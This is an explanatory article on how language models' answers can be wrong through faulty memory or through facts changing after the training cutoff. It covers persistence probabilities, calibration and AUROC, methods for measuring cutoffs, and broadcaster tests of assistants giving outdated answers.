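# Separating uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about whether the fact has since changed

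## Two reasons an answer about the world can be wrong

A language model learns about the world from text collected up to some date, but people keep asking it questions for months or years afterwards. An answer it gives from memory about the present can therefore be wrong for two reasons. The model may never have had the fact right, or the fact may have changed since the text was collected. A reader usually can't tell which from the answer alone, but the two errors need different remedies.

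Suppose someone asks a model in August 2026 who the UK prime minister is, and the model's training data ends in January 2026. The model might name Ed Miliband, who once led the Labour Party but never became prime minister. Or it might name Keir Starmer, who was prime minister in January but left office on 20 July, when Andy Burnham succeeded him (ABC7 New York, *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles*, 2026).

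Both answers are wrong in August, but a newspaper from January would contradict the first and confirm the second. Better learning from the same training text could have prevented the Miliband answer but not the Starmer one, because the text ends before the change. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) describe the same two errors in business in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. A model trained on data from 2022 and asked in 2025 who leads a company may give the former chief executive's name or invent one. They note that most existing methods for detecting factual errors flag both without distinguishing them.

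### The cutoff, and two kinds of doubt

Training data is the text a model learns from, much of it from the web. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well, and those numbers store whatever facts the model can recall. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The query date is the date someone asks the question, and the elapsed time is the gap between the knowledge cutoff and the query date, about seven months in the example.

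Developers can keep training a finished model on new data, but they seldom do. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of how to find a model's real cutoff, gives two reasons: further training is impractical for large models, and new data can damage what the model has already learned, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Major updates are therefore rare, and a model in daily use is always somewhat out of date. The cutoff is also less precise than a single date suggests, since coverage can be uneven and developers' stated dates are hard to interpret. Outdated facts can do harm even when they don't appear in the answer. For example, a model giving health advice may reason from medical knowledge that has recently gone out of date without mentioning it.

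Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, wrote that many facts "come with an expiration date", while most models learn from a snapshot of data from one point in time. In their example, Alaska's capital will very probably be the same in twenty years, but its governor by then is nearly impossible to predict. Even if a model knows both facts perfectly today, its answer about the capital will deserve much more trust later than its answer about the governor.

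Memory uncertainty is doubt about whether an answer was right at the cutoff. Change uncertainty is doubt about whether an answer that was right at the cutoff is still right at the query date. If we ignore wrong answers that have since become right, the chance that an answer is right at the query date is the chance that it was right at the cutoff multiplied by the chance that a right answer has stayed right since.

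### Four cases

The possibilities differ in whether the remembered answer was right at the cutoff and whether the fact has changed since. The table uses the same model, with its January 2026 cutoff, and the same question about the prime minister throughout.

| | Fact unchanged since the cutoff (asked in March 2026) | Fact changed since the cutoff (asked in August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right at the cutoff** | "Keir Starmer": right | "Keir Starmer": a stale answer, once true and no longer so |
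| **Memory wrong at the cutoff** | "Ed Miliband": a plain memory error | "Ed Miliband": still wrong, though now even a perfect memory would have failed. "Andy Burnham": right by accident |

A model's answer can be wrong because the model didn't learn the fact correctly or because the fact has changed since the model's training cutoff. Whether a given fact has changed is the same for every model with that cutoff, regardless of how well the model remembers it. Elbadry and colleagues accordingly label a fact "drifted" if the recorded answer at the cutoff differs from the recorded answer at a later fixed date, whether or not the model ever learned the earlier answer.

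The accidental case matters for testing. Andy Burnham ran for the Labour leadership in 2010 and 2015 and lost both times, according to Xinhua's *Andy Burnham officially becomes British prime minister* (2026). Suppose a model had mistaken one of those defeats for a victory and therefore named Burnham as prime minister. That answer was false in January 2026. It became true on 20 July and was still true on 2 December, when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Andy Burnham repeats two incorrect claims during PMQs* (2026). A test that scored only the final answer would then have given the model full marks. Officeholders who return to office produce the same effect more naturally. A model with a 2023 cutoff that still named Donald Trump as president was wrong in 2023 and right in 2025. When a model gets a changed fact right, though, testers first need to rule out the possibility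 that its training data included text from after its supposed cutoff.

A model can give an outdated name even when nothing has changed since its training cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta to which they assign a cutoff of September 2022, who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020. It answered Toshiba, but the owner was Sharp, and that had not changed by the later reference date. Toshiba's ownership had ended before the training data did, so the model failed to recall a fact that was already settled by its cutoff. The same model, asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, named Tom Wolf. That answer was correct at the cutoff and became wrong only when Josh Shapiro succeeded him.

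How common is the pure case? Less common than one might expect, at least in small models. Elbadry and colleagues put 3,511 questions to each of six models, about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies. On facts that had changed since its cutoff, Llama-2 gave 1,219 wrong answers that they could classify:

- 165 named the person or organization that held the position at the cutoff
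- 190 named one whose tenure had ended even earlier
- 864 matched nobody on record

So only about one wrong answer in seven had once been correct and was now out of date. For Gemma-2-9B, a somewhat larger Google model with a cutoff in June 2024, it was about one in five. These figures are rough, because an answer can match nobody if the record is incomplete or the name matching failed. Models of this size also know little about the coaches of minor football clubs. If a model has a better memory, a larger share of its wrong answers should be merely out of date, since it makes fewer other errors. Still, when a fact has changed, there is often good reason to doubt both that the model remembered it correctly and that its answer is still current.

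### Confidence, calibration and abstention

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. Researchers measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, or from a number it outputs when prompted, such as "90% sure". Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence, about ninety of them are correct.

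Calibration is different from accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticizes the usual way of testing for made-up content because it checks only whether an answer is correct, and so treats a wrong answer given with high confidence the same as one given with suitable doubt. That difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

Dhingra and colleagues argued that a model's confidence in a fact should reflect how hard it is to predict whether the fact will still hold after the period the model has seen. As the years pass, its confidence about Alaska's capital should barely change, while its confidence about who is governor should fall a lot. A model that is well calibrated at its training cutoff may not adjust its confidence in this way.

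The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about officeholders, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%. At the cutoff, 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, which matches the stated confidence, so the ECE is zero. A year later, the same unchanged model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but ten of the right answers in the first group and five in the second are now out of date. That leaves 35 of 50 right in the first group (70%) and 25 of 50 in the second (50%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy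 are 20 and 10 points, and the ECE is 0.15.

A low ECE isn't enough by itself. In the later round, 60 of the 100 answers were right, so a model that gave every answer 60% confidence would have had an ECE of zero without showing which answers to check. Measuring how well a score separates the answers requires a measure of ranking, usually AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). AUROC applies to any score meant to be higher for one class than for another, such as a score for how likely an answer is to be stale. If you pick one stale answer and one current answer at random, AUROC is the probability that the stale one has the higher score, with ties counting half.

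Suppose two stale answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three current ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each stale answer with each current one gives six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three current scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The stale answer therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a score with no information gets 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.83, though it could ruin the calibration.

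Abstention means declining to answer because of doubt. The simplest method is to abstain whenever confidence falls below a threshold. This method is only as reliable as its confidence estimates. If a model is 95% sure in August 2026 that Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister, a threshold of 80% lets the stale answer through. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from mid-2025 or earlier on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, including questions involving outdated information. They concluded that the problem was unsolved and that using larger models helped little. Extra training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average.

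### What happened when broadcasters asked who the pope was

The obvious remedy for outdated training data is retrieval, which means looking up documents before answering, for example by web search. Retrieval should reduce change uncertainty, because how current the answer is then depends on the date of the documents rather than the date of the training data. But assistants with access to current sources have still stated outdated facts to the public.

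The best-documented cases come from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in late May and early June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 of the answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

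One question was "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis had died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. On 28 May, ChatGPT, answering the Finnish broadcaster Yle in Swedish, named Francis as the current leader of the Catholic Church. Over the next two days, Gemini and Copilot gave the Dutch broadcaster NOS the same name. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then, in the next sentence, gave the date of his death, with a link to the Dutch Wikipedia article on him. It evidently had the information that he had died but still gave the outdated answer.

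Other answers were also out of date. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote instead of the one held the previous month. Sometimes the source document was out of date, as when Copilot relied on a 2006 article to tell the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

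The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems, but the 20% figure doesn't measure how often it occurs, because the same grade also covers altered and invented quotations and errors unrelated to elapsed time. For example, Perplexity claimed that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when Czech law doesn't regulate it at all. The study does show that little doubt reached the reader. Across all 3,113 questions, including ones that individual broadcasters added, the assistants declined to answer 17, or 0.5%. In the BBC's first round, about six months earlier, they had declined 3%.

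Those assistants are now a year and a half old, and accuracy in the BBC's own sample improved between the two rounds. But the problem has persisted. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a British test from 2026, Full Fact's fact-checkers put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and analyzed the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or did not reflect a change in a policy or figure. Full Fact grades "timeliness" separately from "factuality", which the broadcasters did not do, and its timeliness criterion includes whether the answer indicates that the model's knowledge may be out of date.

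## How the two probabilities combine and change with time

Memory uncertainty is fixed at the cutoff, because later events can't change whether the model had the fact right on that date. Change uncertainty starts at zero and grows for as long as the model stays in use. A short formula combines the two, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the numbers to put into it.

### Deriving the formula

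An answer that is right at the query date was either right at the cutoff too, or wrong then and right since. No answer can be both, so the probabilities add:

P(right now) = P(right at the cutoff and right now) + P(wrong at the cutoff and right now)

Let m be the probability that the remembered answer was right at the cutoff. Let S, the persistence probability, be the probability that a fact true at the cutoff has stayed true until the query date. The first term is then m × S.

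For the accidental case, the memory must be wrong, the fact must have changed, and the new answer must happen to match the wrong memory. If a is the chance of such a match after a change, the whole formula is:

P(right now) = mS + (1 − m)(1 − S)a

The second term is usually tiny. With m = 0.98, S = 0.61 and a set generously at 0.1, it is about 0.0008. It matters more when there are few possible answers. On a yes/no question, any change turns a wrong answer into a right one, so a = 1. With m = 0.8 and S = 0.6, the first term is then 0.48 and the second 0.08, so one in seven right answers is right by accident.

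S also covers only facts that have held without a break. Facts that lapse and return, such as Donald Trump's presidency, need a further term. For most posts and records, that term is small enough to ignore, so P(right now) ≈ mS.

### What independence assumes

The product mS is exact if S is the probability that the fact is unchanged given that the memory was right. In practice nobody has that conditional probability, so people estimate S from records of how long facts of a given kind last, regardless of what any model remembers. Multiplying that estimate by m assumes that whether the model was right at the cutoff is independent of whether the fact has changed since.

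The assumption fails for facts that were new at the cutoff. Suppose a company appointed a chief executive a month before the training data ended. The data contains years of articles naming the predecessor and only a few naming the new one, so m is low. But S is high, because new chief executives rarely leave within months. For a chief executive who has served twelve years, m is high because the name is well remembered, but S is lower because a departure soon is more likely.

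Take a set of posts in which half are recent appointments, with m = 0.6 and S = 0.95, and half are long-standing, with m = 0.98 and S = 0.5. The average m is 0.79 and the average S is 0.725, and multiplying the averages gives 0.573. The true share of right answers is the average of 0.57 and 0.49, which is 0.53. The gap of about four points is the covariance of m and S, a measure of how far they move together:

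average of mS = (average m × average S) + covariance of m and S

The covariance can also be positive. A frequently changing fact leaves conflicting names in the training text, so it may be both harder to remember and quicker to go out of date. If half the facts have m = 0.95 and S = 0.99, and the other half have m = 0.6 and S = 0.5, multiplying the averages gives 0.577, but the true figure is 0.620.

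So the formula should be applied to each fact separately, with an S that accounts for how long the fact had already held at the cutoff. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, lower a model's confidence using predicted durations. They note that an answer's start date should count, but leave it out for simplicity.

### A constant hazard

The simplest model of S gives a fact the same chance of ending in every short stretch of time. Call that chance per year the hazard rate, h. Divide the elapsed time t into n equal steps. The chance of surviving one step is about 1 − ht/n, and the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − ht/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

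S = exp(−ht)

For a post that changes hands every four years on average, h is 1/4, or 0.25 a year. The chance that the same person still holds the post after a year is 0.75 if the year is treated as a single step, 0.777 with twelve monthly steps, and 0.779 in the limit as the steps get shorter. Half of these tenures end within 2.8 years, because a few very long ones pull the average up to four.

The model's memory of the holder of this post is reliable (m = 0.98). Its memory of an obscure permanent fact, such as a minor painter's birthplace, is less reliable (m = 0.865), but that fact cannot change (h = 0).

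| Time since the cutoff | Holder of the post | Painter's birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.865 |
| Six months | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| One year | 0.763 | 0.865 |
| Two years | 0.594 | 0.865 |
| Four years | 0.361 | 0.865 |

After six months, the answers about the officeholder and the painter's birthplace each have a 0.135 chance of being wrong. For the birthplace, all of that comes from bad memory, while for the officeholder 0.02 comes from bad memory and 0.115 from a possible change since the cutoff. An encyclopedia printed before the cutoff would therefore settle the birthplace but barely reduce the uncertainty about who holds the post now.

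A single confidence figure of 0.865 hides this. It also can't be carried forward, because countless pairs of m and S multiply to 0.865 and each pair implies a different figure next year. With m and h known separately, one can work out when confidence will fall below a chosen threshold c:

t = ln(m / c) / h

For the officeholder and a threshold of 0.8, that is about ten months after the cutoff. The birthplace never gets there.

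The hazard h can be estimated crudely from the share of answers that changed over a known period. In the set of time-dependent questions that Zhang and Choi used, 157 of 322 answers changed between 2018 and 2021. If every answer had the same constant hazard, that hazard would be about 0.22 a year, and 11% of the answers would survive ten years. But if 40% of the answers practically never change and the rest change quickly, the same count implies a hazard of 0.56 a year for the quick ones, and 40% of the answers survive ten years. An average rate estimated from a mixed set of facts can therefore fit the first three years exactly and still be badly wrong about the next seven.

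### When the calendar decides

A constant hazard also implies that a fact's age doesn't affect its risk of changing and that no date is riskier than any other. This is false for many of the facts people ask about.

Virginia bars its governors from serving consecutive terms, so a governor normally leaves after four years, on a date known in advance. A constant rate of h = 0.25, based on the average tenure of about four years, doesn't fit this pattern. In this example, the cutoff is one year before a handover, m is still 0.98, and governors leave early at a rate of 2% a year. S is exp(−0.02t) until the handover and zero afterwards. If the law allowed consecutive terms and the incumbent had a 60% chance of staying, S after the handover date would be 0.6 × exp(−0.02t).

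| Confidence in the remembered governor | Six months after the cutoff | Thirteen months after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 0.25 a year | 0.865 | 0.747 |
| Known handover, no second term | 0.970 | 0 |
| Known handover, 60% chance of a second term | 0.970 | 0.575 |

A constant hazard makes the probability that a governor is still in office too low before the handover and far too high after it. Averaging over many governors doesn't remove the error. If terms last exactly four years and begin at evenly spread dates, the share of governors still in office after t years falls in a straight line, 1 − t/4. Half remain after two years and none after four, while the constant hazard's exponential curve gives 61% and 37%.

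Periodic events are similar. The correct answer to "Which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics?" normally stays the same for four years and then changes within a few weeks. Sometimes the training data already contains the next answer. If it includes Los Angeles as the 2028 host and Brisbane as the 2032 host, a model can name the next host in 2029, provided it correctly identifies the year.

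Some facts can't change. The winner of the 1998 World Cup is as certain in 2026 as in 1999, so any positive hazard adds unwarranted doubt. A few past results do get revised, though. In 2012, cycling's governing body stripped Lance Armstrong of his 1999 Tour de France title.

The general form for all these cases is S = exp(−H), where H is the hazard h added up from the cutoff to the query date, and h can vary over that period. A scheduled handover appears as a sudden jump in H.

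### Where the idea comes from

The distinction and the mathematics are both older than language models. In *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, Drew McDermott of Yale (1982) complained that programs with a database of beliefs about the world confused correcting a mistaken belief with updating an outdated one. They used the same erase operation for both, although the consequences differ. If a database wrongly lists Ed Miliband as prime minister, anything inferred from that must be removed too. If it rightly listed Keir Starmer and he has since left office, the inference that he once appointed a cabinet still stands.

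McDermott's treatment of persistence gave each fact a lifetime during which a program could rely on it unless new information contradicted it. A boulder's location has a lifetime of decades, a sleeping cat's has minutes, and a waking cat's has seconds. When the lifetime runs out, the program treats the fact as unknown rather than false.

He also noticed that a rule about how long a fact lasts can keep renewing itself. Suppose a program has the rule that a boulder in some place now will still be there in fifty years. In fifty years the rule applies again, and so on, which implies that the boulder stays there forever. "If this seems harmless, think about the cat instead," he wrote. To avoid this, the lifetime has to run from an observation. When a language model repeats a remembered answer today, that is not a new observation, so elapsed time must still count from the cutoff.

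Thomas Dean and Keiji Kanazawa of Brown University replaced McDermott's all-or-nothing lifetimes with probabilities, in a program for a robot foreman deciding which trucks to load in which order. In *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (1989), they gave each kind of fact a survivor function, the same as S here, and often used the exponential form. If the chance that a truck is still at the dock drops by 5% every fifteen minutes, it is 81% after an hour. They argued for using probabilities with the example of a newspaper left on a train. The commuter can be fairly sure it will be gone by the next ride without knowing who took it or when. A program that keeps a fact until it can identify the event that ended it would still list the newspaper as on the train.

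Their central equation allows for doubt about when a fact began:

P(true at time t) = ∫ f(z) g(t − z) dz

Here f(z) is the probability density for the fact becoming true at time z, and g is the survivor function. For the fact to hold now, it must have become true at some earlier moment and stayed true since. If f puts a total probability of m at a single moment, the cutoff, the integral reduces to m × g(t), which is mS. Measuring the fact's age from the cutoff introduces no error only when g is exponential, because then the chance that the fact stops being true doesn't depend on its age. For any other curve, age should be measured from when the fact became true.

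Dean and Kanazawa then added a factor for a foreseeable event that would end the fact, such as the store closing for the day, and warned that this factor could count the same departures twice. To avoid the same error, the governor example used only the 2% rate of early departures. An h of 0.25 already includes the handovers, so combining it with a known handover date would count them again.

They acknowledged that the exponential fits many conditions poorly. Such conditions stay very likely for a while and then end mostly around the average duration, whereas an exponential falls fastest at the beginning. As alternatives, they proposed an initial delay with no decay, or a straight-line decline like the one for staggered terms. When their program estimated an exponential from data, it used the average duration as the half-life, which makes the decay too slow. With a four-year average, half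 of the facts would survive four years instead of 37%. In a companion paper, *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation*, Dean and Kanazawa (1989) encoded both causes and persistence in a single probabilistic network.

Jay Weber of the University of Rochester criticized survivor functions in *Familiar Problems in Probabilistic Causal Reasoning* (1989). He objected that a constant rate spreads the causes of change evenly over time, when cars, for example, get stolen more often at night. He also pointed out that multiplying by the survivor function alone assumes that a property never returns once it has ceased. Finally, someone who sees only the rate can't adjust it sensibly. If the survivor function for candy on a coffee table reflects how often people normally use the room, they can't tell how much to change it for a dinner party. Weber preferred to model the events that cause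 change and derive the rate from those. That method is better where the causes are known, as with elections, but for the newspaper on the train we have only a rate.

*Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the exponential form. It multiplies the reliability of a retrieved document by exp(−βt), where β corresponds to h and is near zero for facts such as genetic conditions. On 897 questions about news, a score based on the most decayed passage used in an answer had an AUROC of 0.479 for telling right answers from wrong ones, slightly worse than guessing. The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.556. The paper attributes the poor result to the test, in which every passage was already relevant. Another possible reason is that all news passages got the same β. Unless β differs between facts, the formula adds little to the passages' dates, and here the score could only rank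 answers by the age of their oldest passage.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty. The latter comes from chance, like the next roll of a die, and study can't remove it. The distinction between memory uncertainty and change uncertainty doesn't correspond to this one.

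The main problem is the query date. In January 2026 it was still open whether Keir Starmer would be prime minister in August. By August it was settled, and anyone could look it up. McDermott's logic reflects this asymmetry by allowing many futures but only one past. A model answering from memory in August is like a person guessing the result of a die that has already landed under a cup. The model's doubt is a lack of knowledge, even if the right value of S is the one a good forecaster would have given in January.

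Change uncertainty also includes uncertainty about the rate of change. Suppose a model doesn't know whether a post is volatile, with h = 0.45, or stable, with h = 0.05, and thinks both equally likely. The two-year persistence probability is the average of 0.407 and 0.905, which is 0.656. Using the average rate of 0.25 would give 0.607. Text from before the cutoff could improve S by showing which kind of post it is, but it wouldn't show whether the holder has left.

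Weber went further, arguing that if the world is deterministic, all such probabilities reflect what the reasoner doesn't know, and adding more conditions to a rule can bring its probability as close to one as you like. The difficulty arises even without determinism, because how much of a resignation counts as chance depends on how much the forecaster could have known about it.

Memory uncertainty isn't purely epistemic in the usual sense. If the training text gives two birth years for a minor painter equally often, a model that learned the text perfectly would still assign each year a probability of 50%. For the task of predicting text, this uncertainty is noise that more of the same text won't remove, though another source, such as a parish register, might resolve it.

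The difference between memory uncertainty and change uncertainty is that a source from the time of the cutoff would settle the first, while the second requires a later source.

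## Knowing where memory ends and what today's date is

A model needs both its knowledge cutoff and the query date to work out the elapsed time, and it can be wrong about either. The post from the previous section changes hands every four years on average (h = 0.25), so if two years have passed since the cutoff, the persistence probability is 0.61. A model that thinks six months have passed would get 0.88. A model that assumes today is the cutoff date would get 1, ignoring change altogether.

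Placing the cutoff too early overstates the time elapsed since then and creates needless doubt, while placing today's date too early understates that time.

### Why the cutoff is not a sharp line

A model's training data contains little about the last months before its cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. The model can therefore miss a change from those months, such as the appointment of the new chief executive in the previous section.

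Old copies of pages cause a second problem, which Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, set out to measure. They defined the effective cutoff of a model for a given resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. To find it, they collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles as they stood each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then computed the perplexity of each version, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

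perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A token is a word or a piece of one. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

For three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020, the minimum was in that month, as it should be. For RedPajama it was in 2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons. New web crawls contain a lot of old material, including Wikipedia text on other sites. The filters that remove duplicates also miss copies that differ slightly, so old versions accumulate.

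This method finds the version that dominates the training text, not the latest one, so RedPajama may still have learned a lot about 2022. But for some questions, the dominant version is the one that matters. Cheng and colleagues describe someone who wants tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is in 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022. For that question, elapsed time should run from 2022.

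Training also happens in stages that end at different dates. Developers first pretrain a model on a large collection of text, sometimes finish pretraining on a smaller, better selection, and then post-train the model on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while preference data collected later leaks a little newer information. The paper treats the release date as a strict upper bound on the model's knowledge, unless the developer later updates the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. For example, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a Claude system prompt that describes events from June and July 2026, after the model's training data ended.

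People who test forecasting need the latest date that a model's training data could contain anything about, because one leaked result can spoil a test. Estimating how likely it is that a fact has changed requires an earlier date, up to which the data covers events well enough that the model would probably have learned of a change.

### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes both dates for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Models overview* defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The training data cutoff is the date on which the training data as a whole ends. The gap between them has varied:

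| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | August 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 | None |

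The choice of date matters for the older models. If someone asks Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026 who holds the post with h = 0.25, the persistence probability is 0.78 counted from the reliable cutoff and 0.88 counted from the end of the training data. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, supports using the reliable cutoff. It placed the boundary of Haiku 4.5's knowledge in February 2025, five months before the training data ended.

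Even official pages sometimes confuse the date a model's training data ends with the date up to which its knowledge is reliable. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, but a 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that month as the reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the end of the data. Anthropic first described Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge as most reliable up to March 2025, but *The next generation of Claude Models* later gave January as the reliable date and March as the end of the training data.

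Other developers publish less. *FinCutBench* tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen family and found no explicit cutoff for them in the official sources it examined. For DeepSeek V4.1, it found dates for only some of the material.

### Dating a model's knowledge from its answers

Cheng and colleagues' method needs the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which most commercial services don't provide. *LLMLagBench* needs only the model's answers to questions. Its team at the University of Lodz sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 of the questions by hand, about seven per week of news. Each is about a fact that nobody could have reliably known before the news came out, such as the date of an actor's death. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer,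 and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

The next step is to put the scores in order of event date and look for sudden drops. LLMLagBench uses an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which chooses the set of change points that minimizes

total cost = Σ (cost of each segment) + penalty × number of change points

A segment's cost is often the sum of its scores' squared distances from their average. Suppose a model scores 2 on ten questions in a row and 0 on the next ten. If all twenty scores form one segment, their average is 1 and each score is 1 away from it, so the cost is 20. A change point after the tenth question reduces the cost to zero, so the algorithm adds it if the penalty is below 20. The penalty keeps the algorithm from splitting the series at every lucky guess.

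The results often differ from what developers state and from what models answer when someone asks them for their cutoff:

| Model | Stated by the developer | Reported by the model | Measured change points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
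| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second change point is close to the model's stated cutoff. The paper suggests that pretraining on data up to early 2023 may have been followed by selective updates.

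Claude's first drop seems to come from declining more questions about 2023 and 2024, rather than from answering less accurately. It declined 28.7% of the questions in the first period and 46.8% in the second. If a refusal scores zero, as the scale implies, its average on the questions it answered was about 1.75 in both periods. GPT-OSS-120B did much worse after its change point. It declined only 32% of the later questions, and its average on those it answered fell from about 0.77 to 0.28.

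The February 2023 change point may also not reflect Claude's own training. Eleven of the tested models, from nine developers, have their first change point on 19 or 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that nine companies all ended a training stage in the same two weeks. The questions may get harder around that date, or a web collection that many developers use may contain less material from then on. Grok-4 shows no drop there, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation unless they affect only weaker models. The final change points vary much more between models and are better evidence of where each model's knowledge ends.

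Any measured cutoff also depends on how far accuracy must fall before a model's knowledge is considered to have ended. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) sets the threshold halfway between a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and the accuracy of guessing. If a model scores 90% on the older facts and guessing would score 25%, the threshold is 57.5%, and the cutoff is the last quarter in which the model's accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above it. A model can therefore be wrong about many facts from the months just before its measured cutoff.

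### Why models misreport their own cutoff

*LLMLagBench* includes 23 models whose developers had stated a cutoff. Of these, 17 gave an earlier date than their developers did, and the other six gave the same date. The earlier dates are likely because a model's training text can't contain much about that model but does contain discussions of earlier chatbots and their cutoffs. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. Four of the six matches were Llama models, and at least some Llama versions come with a prompt that contains the cutoff, so these four may have repeated it.

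The problem has continued in newer models. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Stealth Model Swap?*, users reported that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024, or August 2025 in another interface, while the documentation listed 1 December 2025. One user turned off web search and asked for the latest dated news on the war in Ukraine, and the answer stopped in late June 2024. A model that is wrong about its cutoff may therefore also leave out later events it has learned about. But this was one user's test, and others in the thread suspected that OpenAI was sending requests to an older model.

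A developer can put the cutoff in the system prompt, as Anthropic does for Claude, instead of relying on the model's estimate. This settles one of the two dates if the developer chooses the right cutoff.

### The year a model assumes

A model has to estimate today's date unless the prompt or a tool supplies it. Its knowledge cutoff is a poor estimate because nobody outside the developer uses the model that early. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists a reliable cutoff of May 2025, a release date of 24 November 2025 and retirement no sooner than a year after release. The model will therefore be in use from about six months to at least eighteen months after its cutoff. If people use it evenly over the year after release, the best estimate without a date is that about a year has passed since the cutoff.

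Models tend to assume that hardly any time has passed. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University measured the year models assume it is in two ways.

In the associative task, the researchers give the model the words "In 1960 there" and compare how probable the past forms "was" and "were" are as the next word with how probable the present and future forms "is", "are" and "will" are. They repeat this for every year in a range. The tense-implied year is the first for which the past forms are less probable than the others. In the declarative task, they ask the model for the current year in ten different wordings and average the answers.

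The tense-implied year was a good estimate of the pretraining cutoff. Across 13 base models, which have only been through pretraining, its average error was 0.85 years. The average error was 2.71 years for Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method, which was designed to find the dominant version of a resource rather than the end of the data. Eight of the 13 tense-implied years were too early and only one was too late, as one would expect if the training data covers the last months before the cutoff thinly. Adding a month to the phrase reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but the estimate for OLMo2-7B was then five years too late.

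The year a model states comes from post-training. Before that stage, OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave years that averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023, the year its data ended, to all ten prompts. When the researchers removed every example containing a year, the model consistently answered 2021. When they instead shifted all the years in the conversations by a fixed number, the stated year shifted by almost exactly that number.

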